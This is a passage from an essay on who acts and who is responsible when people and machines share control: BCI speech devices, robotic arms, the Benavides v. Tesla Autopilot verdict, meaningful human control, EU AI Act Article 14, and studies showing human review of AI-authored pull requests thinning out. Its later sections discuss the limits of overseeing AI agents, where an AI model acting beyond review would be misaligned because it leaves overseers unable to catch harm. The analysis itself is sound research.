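Research on users has focused on whether the devices are usable. In *Using brain-computer interfaces* (2019), Kögel, Schmid and colleagues reviewed 73 publications up to May 2017. Of these, 45 were purely quantitative, 10 were qualitative and 18 mixed the two. Researchers often asked users about comfort, workload and satisfaction, but seldom explored in depth how users experienced themselves.

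A later review of only qualitative research, *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024), found 36 papers, all from Western countries, 28 of which used semi-structured interviews. Twenty-six concerned DBS, mostly for Parkinson's disease, and only seven concerned EEG-based BCIs. Autonomy was a central topic in 20 papers, but Starke and colleagues conclude that researchers have relatively neglected agency and self-perception. Users have therefore said much more about living with a stimulator than about moving something jointly with a program.

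Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency*, propose an "Agency Map" that could make such interviews more systematic. It has four dimensions, which may affect one another: authenticity, privacy, self-trust and responsibility. Roskies (2021), in *Dimensions of Agency*, a commentary on the map, points out that until recently neuroethicists had largely ignored trust. An interviewer could use the map to question the farmer whose speech device turned "goat" into "coat":

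- Do the sentences sound like him? (authenticity)
- Does he worry that the device will say something he meant to keep to himself? (privacy)
- When the device produces a word he did not expect, does he doubt the device or his own memory? (self-trust)
- Would he apologise for a rude remark that the device got wrong? (responsibility)

Self-trust also helps explain the epilepsy interviews. Patient 6 said that with warnings she could make decisions without worrying about what might happen, but the same kind of warning seems to have destroyed Patient 3's confidence in her own plans.

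The map uses "agency" more broadly than Glannon does. A prisoner under constant surveillance has almost no privacy, but he can still plan and write a letter. Similarly, a device could damage a user's life in all four dimensions while she remains the only one acting. The map is a good guide to what users may gain or lose, but it isn't designed to settle who moved the cup.

### What users mean by "control"

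The people in these studies are not typical of everyone who might use a device. Kögel and colleagues had little success recruiting their nine interviewees through patient organisations, so they relied on research teams and on the contacts of people they had already interviewed. Some participants had joined BCI trials out of curiosity or to help the research. People who dislike the technology, or cannot make it work, are less likely to appear in such samples. The finding that all eight users felt like agents is therefore weak evidence of what proportion of all users would feel the same.

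One interview, with Patient 3, is enough to show that a device can leave every decision to its user and still make her feel less in control. It does not establish how common this is, or how much of her depression came from the device, because she had been depressed before and the study had no comparison group.

People also use "control" to mean different things. When the man who played cricket said that he felt more in control, he meant control over his day. When Nicole said "I can make a machine do it", she meant control over a machine. An engineer might mean how much weight the blending rule gives the user's input. A user can easily have more of one kind of control and less of another. For example, a wheelchair that plans its own route may give its user less control over the journey but more control over her week.

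The word "autonomy" is just as hard to interpret. Richter notes that a patient may use it to mean independence while the researcher means self-determination. He also describes a case that the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer thought was about authenticity and Glannon thought was about autonomy, though Kraemer based her conclusions on one patient's testimony. Philosophers have likewise inferred a good deal from the Toronto patient's remark about his battery, though it might have been better to ask him what he meant.

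More detailed interviews can help researchers learn what mental gestures and strategies people use to communicate through a decoder. The legal scholar Jennifer Chandler discussed one such method, the microphenomenological interview, at the Neuroethics Society's *Hybrid Minds* panel. Ian Burkhart, who took part in a trial of an implant that restored movement to his arm and hand, spoke at the same event about how he related to the implant. If a user says that he imagines squeezing a ball and then waits, researchers can compare this with recordings from his brain, but they have nothing comparable to check when he says that the arm is part of him.

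### Accuracy, control and ownership of speech

If a robotic arm takes an odd route to the right cup, its user still gets her coffee. The words of a sentence usually matter more than the path of an arm, because they are part of what the speaker wants to express. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, base their account of speech devices on this difference. They add that people usually know where they want their hand to go, but often begin sentences with only "hazy intentions", such as to agree, complain or be kind, and settle on the words while speaking.

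A speech device can be accurate in two senses. It is technically accurate if each stage, from the recording of brain activity to the synthetic voice, faithfully represents the stage before. It is semantically accurate if it says what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy does not guarantee semantic accuracy, because the user's signal may be imperfect and a language model may alter the result. Semantic accuracy is hard to measure when the user's intention was vague, since there is no finished sentence in the user's head to compare with the output.

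Maslen and Rainey adopt Steinert et al.'s distinctions between kinds of control. Executory control is control over whether something happens and what it is. Guidance control is the ability to shape an action while carrying it out. Veto control is the ability to stop it. Maslen and Rainey think selecting the goal usually matters most for a movement device, and a user may be glad to leave the rest to the machine. Someone using a speech device needs more guidance control, because the goal and the words take shape together.

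Ownership concerns what the device says. On their account, a sentence is the user's own if she would endorse it after reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her values, desires and beliefs over time, or for another reason she can give, such as having changed her mind. Neither accuracy nor control is enough. A device might reproduce a passing cruel thought word for word, and the user might rightly disown it. People also sometimes own words they did not produce, as when they tell a friend "You took the words out of my mouth."

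Maslen and Rainey separate ownership from the sense of agency. They say that users of a robotic arm can feel estranged from an act even when they are satisfied that it was what they intended, and they cite Gilbert and colleagues' epilepsy trial as evidence. But that trial involved no robotic arm, and its implant carried out no acts. The distinction is still plausible, but it needs other evidence.

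Language models do not always reduce the user's control. In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) compare their usual role to autocorrect. They argue that decoding from brain activity alone is so inaccurate that a language model generally brings the output closer to what the user meant. If they are right, a rule against language models would make the farmer's output depend more on his own brain signals but match his intended sentences less often. They accept that the case is different when a model works like autocomplete and supplies words the user has not yet tried to say.

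### A sentence he would not have written

Suppose a neighbour invites the farmer to supper. He tries to say "I can't come", and the device decodes all three words correctly. The language model then extends the sentence to "I can't come, but it means the world to me that you asked." The farmer has never told anyone that anything meant the world to him. He would have stopped at "come", or perhaps added that a cow was about to calve. But the sentence is friendly enough, so he approves it and the device reads it out.

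Technical accuracy applies only to the first three words, because he produced no brain signal for the others to match. Whether the sentence is semantically accurate depends on what he had in mind, which he may not know himself. If he meant only to decline, the model added a sentiment, but if he vaguely meant to decline nicely, it may have supplied the wording.

His approval gives him executory control, because he decided that the sentence should go out and could have held it back. It does not give him guidance control over the second half. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, reach the same conclusion about any system that offers a finished draft for review. Someone who can only accept or reject a sentence has not shaped it. He would have some guidance control if he could cut everything after "come", and more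 if he could steer the sentence as it formed. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that ways to do this remain largely conceptual. Continuous review would require faster decoding, which would probably mean relying even more on prediction.

On the standard view, saying the sentence to his neighbour is the farmer's action, because he intended to release those words and his intention caused the device to speak them. The neighbour can reasonably cook for one fewer. The farmer also cannot easily disclaim the content. Maslen and Rainey argue that a user can be responsible for producing an utterance without being blameworthy for its particular content. That is convincing if a device speaks before the user can check the words, but much less so once he has read and approved them. They note that people using predictive text have this chance to check, because sending a message takes a further step after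 drafting it.

But approving the wording does not make him its author. If he had signed and sent a card with a printed verse, nobody would think he had composed the verse. An advocate of distributed agency can fairly say that the wording came partly from the farmer and partly from the program, but it does not follow that both of them declined the invitation.

Approval also doesn't guarantee ownership. For Maslen and Rainey, the sentence is his only if he would endorse it on reflection, but he can approve it in a moment without reflecting. If correcting it would take two more minutes of hard concentration, he may be too tired to try and accept a sentence he merely tolerates. The device would register the same approval if he were delighted with it.

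Reading the sentence may also change the farmer's mind about what he meant, as the device's suggestion did in his message to his daughter. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who reacts to a prediction with "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" If the farmer decides that he was touched by the invitation, he may have discovered a feeling he already had or adopted one because he read it in the sentence. Glannon's account has a similar difficulty with stimulators that affect a patient's judgement. The farmer has a reason to question the words if he knows the program wrote them, but he can no longer consult the opinion he had before he read them.

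Maslen and Rainey also suggest that past authorship and endorsement could be enough for present ownership, for example when a program has learned what a user tends to say. This works well for habitual phrases but badly if the farmer has said for twenty years that he will never sell the farm and is now considering it. A program trained on his old messages may finish his sentence with his old opinion, and his family will think it sounds like him.

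If a chatbot drafted the whole reply from the neighbour's invitation, the farmer might only choose between drafts. He could still own the one he chose, much as a minister can own a speech that somebody else wrote, but the neighbour would learn less about him from it. He may accept that in order to answer a dinner invitation quickly. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues would prefer slower speech with more control when a user is consenting to an operation, and they suggest letting users switch between settings. The people he talks to can also help by asking a further question before they act on an important answer.

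### Speech without an attempt to speak

A device that speaks continuously cannot wait for the user to approve each sentence, so it has to recognise from brain activity alone when the user is trying to speak. This is difficult because decoders detect attempted speech from activity in the sensorimotor cortex, and some parts of that region also become active when people listen or read.

Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, tested this with a man and a woman who had lost intelligible speech after brainstem strokes. The man had a grid of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain, and the woman had a grid of 253. The researchers used three programs in sequence. The first detected an apparent attempt to speak, the second checked that the activity did not come from reading or listening, and the third chose one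 of ten words. The participants attempted the words whenever they liked, while a podcast played in some sessions and after reading part of an article in others.

The system produced no false activations in 63.2 minutes of reading and listening, or in six minutes during which the man silently thought about his answers to personal questions, such as what his happiest childhood memory was. The one false activation came from a laugh, in a session without any reading or listening. The system detected 95.6 per cent of his real attempts and 98 per cent of hers.

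Silva and colleagues then reanalysed the same recordings without the second program and with a detector trained only on attempts to speak. False activations now occurred as often as every 27.2 seconds for the woman and every 180 seconds for the man. Their brain activity was the same in both analyses, so whether they had executory control depended on how the researchers had built and trained the software.

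The results are more reassuring about privacy. The researchers could not decode what either participant was reading. They could decode what the woman heard, but only from her temporal lobe, and a program trained on her attempted speech did poorly at it. A speech device of this kind is therefore unlikely to repeat a podcast or read out a private letter. However, a false activation would produce a word, because the third program has to choose one, and the user might have neither heard nor meant it. With a larger vocabulary and a language model, the word might even become part of a plausible sentence.

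The study involved only two people, and the live tests used ten words. Error rates were similar when the researchers checked detection on recordings with vocabularies of 104 and 1,024 words. Only one man was recorded reminiscing silently, for six minutes, which is limited evidence about private thoughts over a lifetime.

The second program could also add a delay of one or two seconds in a faster system, and Silva and colleagues asked both participants whether the greater reliability would be worth the wait. The man preferred the slower, more reliable system in every setting. The woman wanted it for formal occasions such as a presentation at work, but in informal conversation she strongly preferred to answer immediately, even if the device sometimes said things she had not tried to say.

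## How observers and courts assign responsibility

Suppose a speech device produces an insult that its user never tried to say, and her sister walks out. The sister may blame the user, the company that made the device, or the device itself. If people regularly blamed machines as they blame one another, advocates of distributed agency could argue that people already treat the machine as a second agent in everyday moral life. Much of the evidence on how people assign blame comes from cars that share the driving with a person, including one crash for which a jury assigned percentages of fault to the driver and the manufacturer.

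### Ordinary action, with exceptions

Like Rathkopf, who compares BCIs to complex tools, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020) that people should generally treat action through a BCI as conventional action. One obstacle is the definition of action as "willed bodily movement". If the woman with the robotic arm deliberately throws coffee over her brother, none of her limbs moves, so read literally, the definition implies that she has not acted. Rainey and colleagues want law and policy to broaden it. The word "willed" is worth keeping because it excludes movements that a decoder produces from a stray thought.

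Their exceptions cover users who cannot control the brain activity that drives the device, or cannot foresee what it will lead to. *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility* (Vukov and Rempala, 2020) discusses two of their examples, Necessary Nina and Recreational Rick, who each run into somebody with a brain-controlled wheelchair. Nina has no other way of getting about independently, while Rick could have walked. The risk was similar, but Rick deserves more of the blame because he could have avoided it much more easily.

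Vukov and Rempala add that blame comes in degrees and depends on more than need. Training is one factor, and Nina will have had weeks of it while Rick may have had none. People may also blame Nina more if she sprains the ankle of a professional marathon runner the day before a big race, and more again if she is flippant about it. Vukov and Rempala recommend starting with blame because these factors are easier to judge than how much control she had. But some of the factors have nothing to do with who acted. Nina's remorse or flippancy after the collision, for example, cannot change whether she was steering.

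### A plan for later, carried out now

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Daniel Miller thinks that BCIs could expose their users to a special kind of bad luck. In his first, easy case, a man with BCI-controlled prosthetic arms is at a dull meeting and finds himself vividly imagining throwing a glass of water in a colleague's face. The BCI wrongly registers the image as a command, and the arms throw the water. Miller does not blame the man, because the daydream was involuntary.

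In the harder case, Terry is standing on top of a skyscraper with a business rival, Gary. Terry forms a plan to push Gary off on some future occasion if their dealings go badly, but moments later his conscience troubles him and he abandons it. Barry forms the same plan in the same situation, but he depends on a BCI to move his prosthetic arms. The device mistakes his plan for an intention to push now, and the arms push Gary to his death. Barry would have abandoned the plan as quickly as Terry did, but he can't excuse himself by saying that his mind had wandered, because he formed the plan voluntarily.

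Three plausible claims conflict here:

1. Two people cannot differ in how blameworthy they are if they differ only in things beyond their control.
2. Barry and Terry differ only in the device's mistake and its result, which were beyond Barry's control.
3. Barry is more to blame than Terry, because his plan led to a death and he had learned in training that BCIs can make this mistake.

Philosophers call it moral luck when someone's blameworthiness depends on things beyond their control, as when only one of two reckless drivers happens to hit a pedestrian. Miller accepts that everyone may face some moral luck, but thinks BCI users would face additional moral luck. They would be exposed to it almost all the time, and when they used a BCI to drive a car, either the BCI or the car could fail.

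The same problem arises for punishment. Miller imagines Jerry, whose car occasionally veers to the right. He can't afford to repair it, and he has no other way to get to work. One evening the car veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter, even though the swerve was not his action, because he could have foreseen it. Barry also knew that his equipment sometimes failed, so it seems he should be punished too.

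Miller solves both problems by denying that Barry is to blame for the death. Barry had the ability to foresee it, but expecting him to use that ability would have been unreasonable, because he would have had to check how the device might act on every passing plan. Miller cites focus groups in which people doubted they could use a BCI speller for more than about an hour and said even ice cubes dropping in the kitchen could break their concentration. Jerry only has to decide whether to drive, but Barry would have to monitor himself all day. Barry is still to blame for planning a murder, as Terry is, but not for committing one.

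Miller rejects the reply that Barry need only watch for murderous plans, arguing that there are too many kinds of wrongful plan for anyone to monitor them all. In one of his examples, a woman plans to submit a fraudulent tax return after answering a text message, but her prosthetic hand submits it immediately. This argument is not fully convincing, because people take more care with boiling water than with cold, and we could similarly expect Barry to guard against murder but not tax fraud. A better defence is that Barry cannot inspect a plan until he has formed it, and by then the device may already be carrying it out. He could refuse to hold meetings on top of skyscrapers, but it would be strange to take that precaution before he had thought of pushing anyone off.

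It would still be wrong for Barry to shrug off the death. Miller borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's term "agent-regret" for the special regret of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may be just as sorry about the death but does not feel agent-regret. Gary's family might also reasonably refuse to be in the same room as Barry. None of this blame or regret passes to the device. Miller says the movement of Barry's arms is hardly an action, so nobody pushed Gary, although a court might well ask why a company was selling arms that could do this.

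Jerry's example also shows that a person can be liable for a movement he did not control. This is a problem for an argument in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions*, which concerns people with ALS who have lost all voluntary movement. Self-administered assisted suicide requires the person to control the taking of the lethal substance. According to the article, control through a BCI could plausibly be accepted because the law already holds users liable for harm they do to others with one. But a user might be liable because she was careless with an unreliable device. Her liability would then be a reason to doubt that she had enough control for an irreversible decision.

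### What people say when asked

Most survey respondents hold the user responsible. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that a majority of the BCI researchers surveyed by Nijboer and colleagues thought users were responsible for the actions and messages they produced with a device. The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that a survey of people in Germany by Jennifer Schmid, Orsolya Friedrich and colleagues found strong support for holding users responsible and for the view that actions through a BCI are still human actions.

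Users apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least for failed or harmful actions. The users Kögel and colleagues interviewed were more divided about errors. Users have an interest in denying responsibility for harm, but they also know better than the public how often the device makes mistakes.

People can hold the user responsible without believing that only the user acts. Some ethicists in the review compare a BCI user to a driver, but others compare her to a parent or a dog owner. If a dog bites the postman, the dog has acted, but its owner may still have to pay. These surveys therefore suggest that sharing control does not relieve the user of responsibility, but they provide little evidence about whether the device is an agent.

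Experiments on driving come closer to that question, because participants can blame the machine directly. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a primary and a secondary driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver, human or machine, and considered that driver the cause of the death. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less and saw it as less of a cause.

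The result for a single error supports distributed agency better than the result for two errors, since participants blamed a machine where they would have blamed a person. But people also blame storms for power cuts, and a participant who blames the car may have its manufacturer in mind. The result for two errors suggests that people judge the two drivers differently. If participants had been dividing a fixed amount of blame, two errors should have reduced the blame for both drivers. They may think that the human has a duty to catch the machine's errors, or they may prefer to blame someone who can feel guilty. On either explanation, the amount of blame does not measure how much of the driving the machine did.

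Awad and colleagues conclude that if jurors think like the study's participants, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty software, and national safety laws may work better.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives an account of the drive, most of which neither side disputed. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. Autopilot limited him to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode the limit but left the steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

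As the car approached a junction where the road ended, its sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

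McGee told the police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." He later testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and that the car would not stop at signs, but he had thought it would stop for a parked car. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on Card Sound Road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over afterward, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot.

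Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective because Tesla had not restricted it to suitable roads and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that a similar defence had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking.

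In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla therefore had to pay a third of the compensation, along with punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The award breaks down as follows, using figures from Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*:

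| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation, Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). It then asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it (Tesla, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

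Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

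The verdict neither confirms nor refutes the worry that juries will be lenient with manufacturers. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, but it still assigned most of the fault to the driver, and these jurors heard far more about how Tesla had designed and sold the system than someone reading a short description of a crash would.

### What the percentages divide

The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, leaving no share for Autopilot itself. Autopilot's absence from the lawsuit doesn't explain this, because McGee wasn't a party either and the jury still assigned him fault. The jury could divide responsibility between a man and a company without deciding whether the software was an agent.

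The jury held McGee and Tesla responsible for different actions, taken at different times, that together caused the crash. McGee drove through a stop sign while looking for his phone. Tesla had designed a system that could be used on that road and had let him keep using it after repeated lapses of attention. Responsibility can be divided in this way only if both parties helped cause the harm, but they need not have acted jointly.

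The percentages are also a poor measure of how much of the driving each of them did. Suppose Tesla had plainly warned McGee, every time he switched on Autopilot, that the car might not stop for a parked vehicle. A jury would probably have assigned Tesla a smaller share, even if McGee had ignored the warning and the car had steered the same way. Damages are an even worse measure. Marquette Law School points out that if McGee had been the one injured, the same split would have left him with nothing in most states, which do not compensate people who bear most of the fault for their own injuries.

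A jury could treat a robotic arm the same way. If the arm scalds a visitor, the jury might give the woman using it 20 per cent of the fault for lifting a full cup when the arm had been jerking all morning, and the manufacturer 80 per cent for ignoring complaints about the jerking. The jury would first need to know whether the arm had followed her signal. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* warns that in young patients, whose frontal lobes are still developing, it may be difficult to tell an intended harmful movement from a decoding error. The best evidence might be the device's records, which the manufacturer may hold. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the victims' side that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for this in October 2025.

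An advocate of distributed agency can reply that courts look for someone who can pay compensation and whom a penalty might deter, rather than trying to discover who acted. Autopilot has no money and a fine would not deter it, so a court would assign it no share of responsibility even if it were an agent in every philosophical sense. The law also treats things as parties when this is convenient, without supposing that they act. Under maritime law, for instance, people can bring a claim against a ship.

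This reply is sound, so the fact that Autopilot was assigned no share of the responsibility is not evidence against the software being an agent. But the same practical needs also explain the split between McGee and Tesla, so advocates of distributed agency cannot cite that split as support.

The arguments in the Benavides appeal support this view of the law. Tesla says the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, and the three attorneys general say excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026. If a similar bill passes, the victims of the next crash may receive less money, even if the driver and the software shared control in the same way.

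## What the dispute means for human oversight

The Benavides jury divided the fault six years after the crash, but lawmakers who require human oversight want someone to step in before a crash. What that person needs in order to step in depends partly on who acts when people and machines work together.

If human intention governs the action, the overseer must be able to direct the system and stop it. She has to see what it is doing, have some idea of what it will do next, and be able to give it a command that takes effect in time.

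An advocate of distributed agency will ask for more than a stop button, because the machine may already have shaped what the overseer wants and what she can choose from. Suppose a librarian buys books with the help of a program that proposes fifty titles a month. She can cross out any of them or switch the program off, but she never sees the titles it left out. After two years, she may believe that nobody writes about beekeeping any more. A stop button doesn't help with this, but it would help to look through a publisher's catalogue now and then, or to write down what the library needs before she opens the list.

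Even those who think that only the person acts should want the librarian to check the catalogue, because she can't direct a purchase that never occurs to her. The two positions emphasise different safeguards, but an overseer can use both.

A stop button is also less useful when the machine acts on the overseer's body. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that range from gentle prompts, which leave the final decision to the user, to muscle stimulation that may be impossible to resist in the moment. The paper draws on Latour's idea of distributed agency and concludes that such devices act together with their users and are not neutral tools. Whether or not that is right, a person may be unable to press a stop button with a hand that the device is moving.

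### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard for oversight, "meaningful human control," comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control over the use of lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be present without being in control, for instance if her whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may lack meaningful control if she doesn't understand what the system can do.

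They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands the system and can take moral responsibility for it.

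One of their examples shows why good results are not enough for tracking. A program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies and classified new pictures correctly. But it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in it. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A robotic arm that always fetched cup A would have the same defect.

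Tracing comes from the way people judge drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and the system still failed, the responsibility may trace back to them.

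Meaningful human control therefore doesn't require a single human agent. The system must track human reasons, but these may belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) likewise interprets the account as meant for systems that many people build and run, and considers it satisfied if both conditions hold for some of those people. *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the tracking condition to the "human-AI system" as a whole.

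This gives advocates of distributed agency only half of what they want, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spread control over many people but treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which those people act. They cite Clark and Chalmers in support, which fits the earlier point that the extended mind extends existing persons without creating new ones.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track, which is convenient for an aircraft but awkward for a neuroprosthesis. Suppose a manufacturer thinks swearing is wrong and builds a speech device that leaves out swear words. When a farmer using the device drops a hammer on his foot and tries to swear, it produces "Goodness". The device has tracked the manufacturer's moral reasons, and the manufacturer understands how it works, so it may meet both conditions for meaningful human control. Santoni de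 Sio and van den Hoven could reply that only the relevant reasons count, and that here those are the farmer's. That is surely correct, but the farmer's protection then depends on a separate moral argument about whose reasons are relevant, which their conditions don't supply.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to settle whose reasons count by looking at people's roles. The head of a research group has reasons to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and a program that answers her email should track those reasons. This approach works well when people act in an official role, but it helps less with the farmer, whose swearing isn't part of one.

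### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

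- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

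Most of this list fits the view that human intention governs, because it describes a person who understands the machine and can overrule it. The mention of a safe state is sensible because a stopped machine can still be dangerous, as when a robotic arm freezes while holding boiling coffee over a baby.

The item on automation bias partly supports the other side, because it implies that the machine can affect the judgement the overseer is supposed to exercise. But awareness is a weak remedy. A recruiter who has seen a program rank a candidate seventh may know all about automation bias and still be unable to tell whether she agrees because the ranking is right or because she saw it first. She could find out by ranking some of the candidates herself before seeing the program's ranking, but Article 14 does not specifically require this.

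It also does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products under European safety law, such as medical devices. A brain-controlled arm that uses AI would probably belong to the second group, while an ordinary program for writing software generally belongs to neither.

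Baum and colleagues see a deeper problem with rules of this kind, which rest on models of oversight in which a system has identifiable points where a person can intervene. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps, may take dozens of small actions an hour. Having a person approve each one would leave little point in using the agent, but a person who reviews only the overall pattern may notice harm only after it has happened.

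### Reviewers with too much to read

Software companies have already run into this problem. Programmers normally submit a change to a shared program as a "pull request", which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

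| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than their share, because the total number of pull requests also grew by a factor of 3.1. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 went through without human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 of them went through unreviewed. The company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

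The evidence points more towards overwork than automation bias. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers had more code than they could read, and do not seem to have approved AI code uncritically because they trusted it. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes automatically.

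Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-authored changes were not followed by more bug fixes than expected. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80 per cent of those that showed no sign of AI, and the median gap between these and the ones that did was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review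 rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any use of AI, so they were already getting less review than others.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, though one might hope they would get more.

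These figures show how often people looked at the code, not how many mistakes they caught. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all. A company could find out by planting known errors among the changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could do this every month at little cost, and it would learn more than it would by having reviewers sign a form saying they are aware of automation bias.

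### Porting Bun in eleven days

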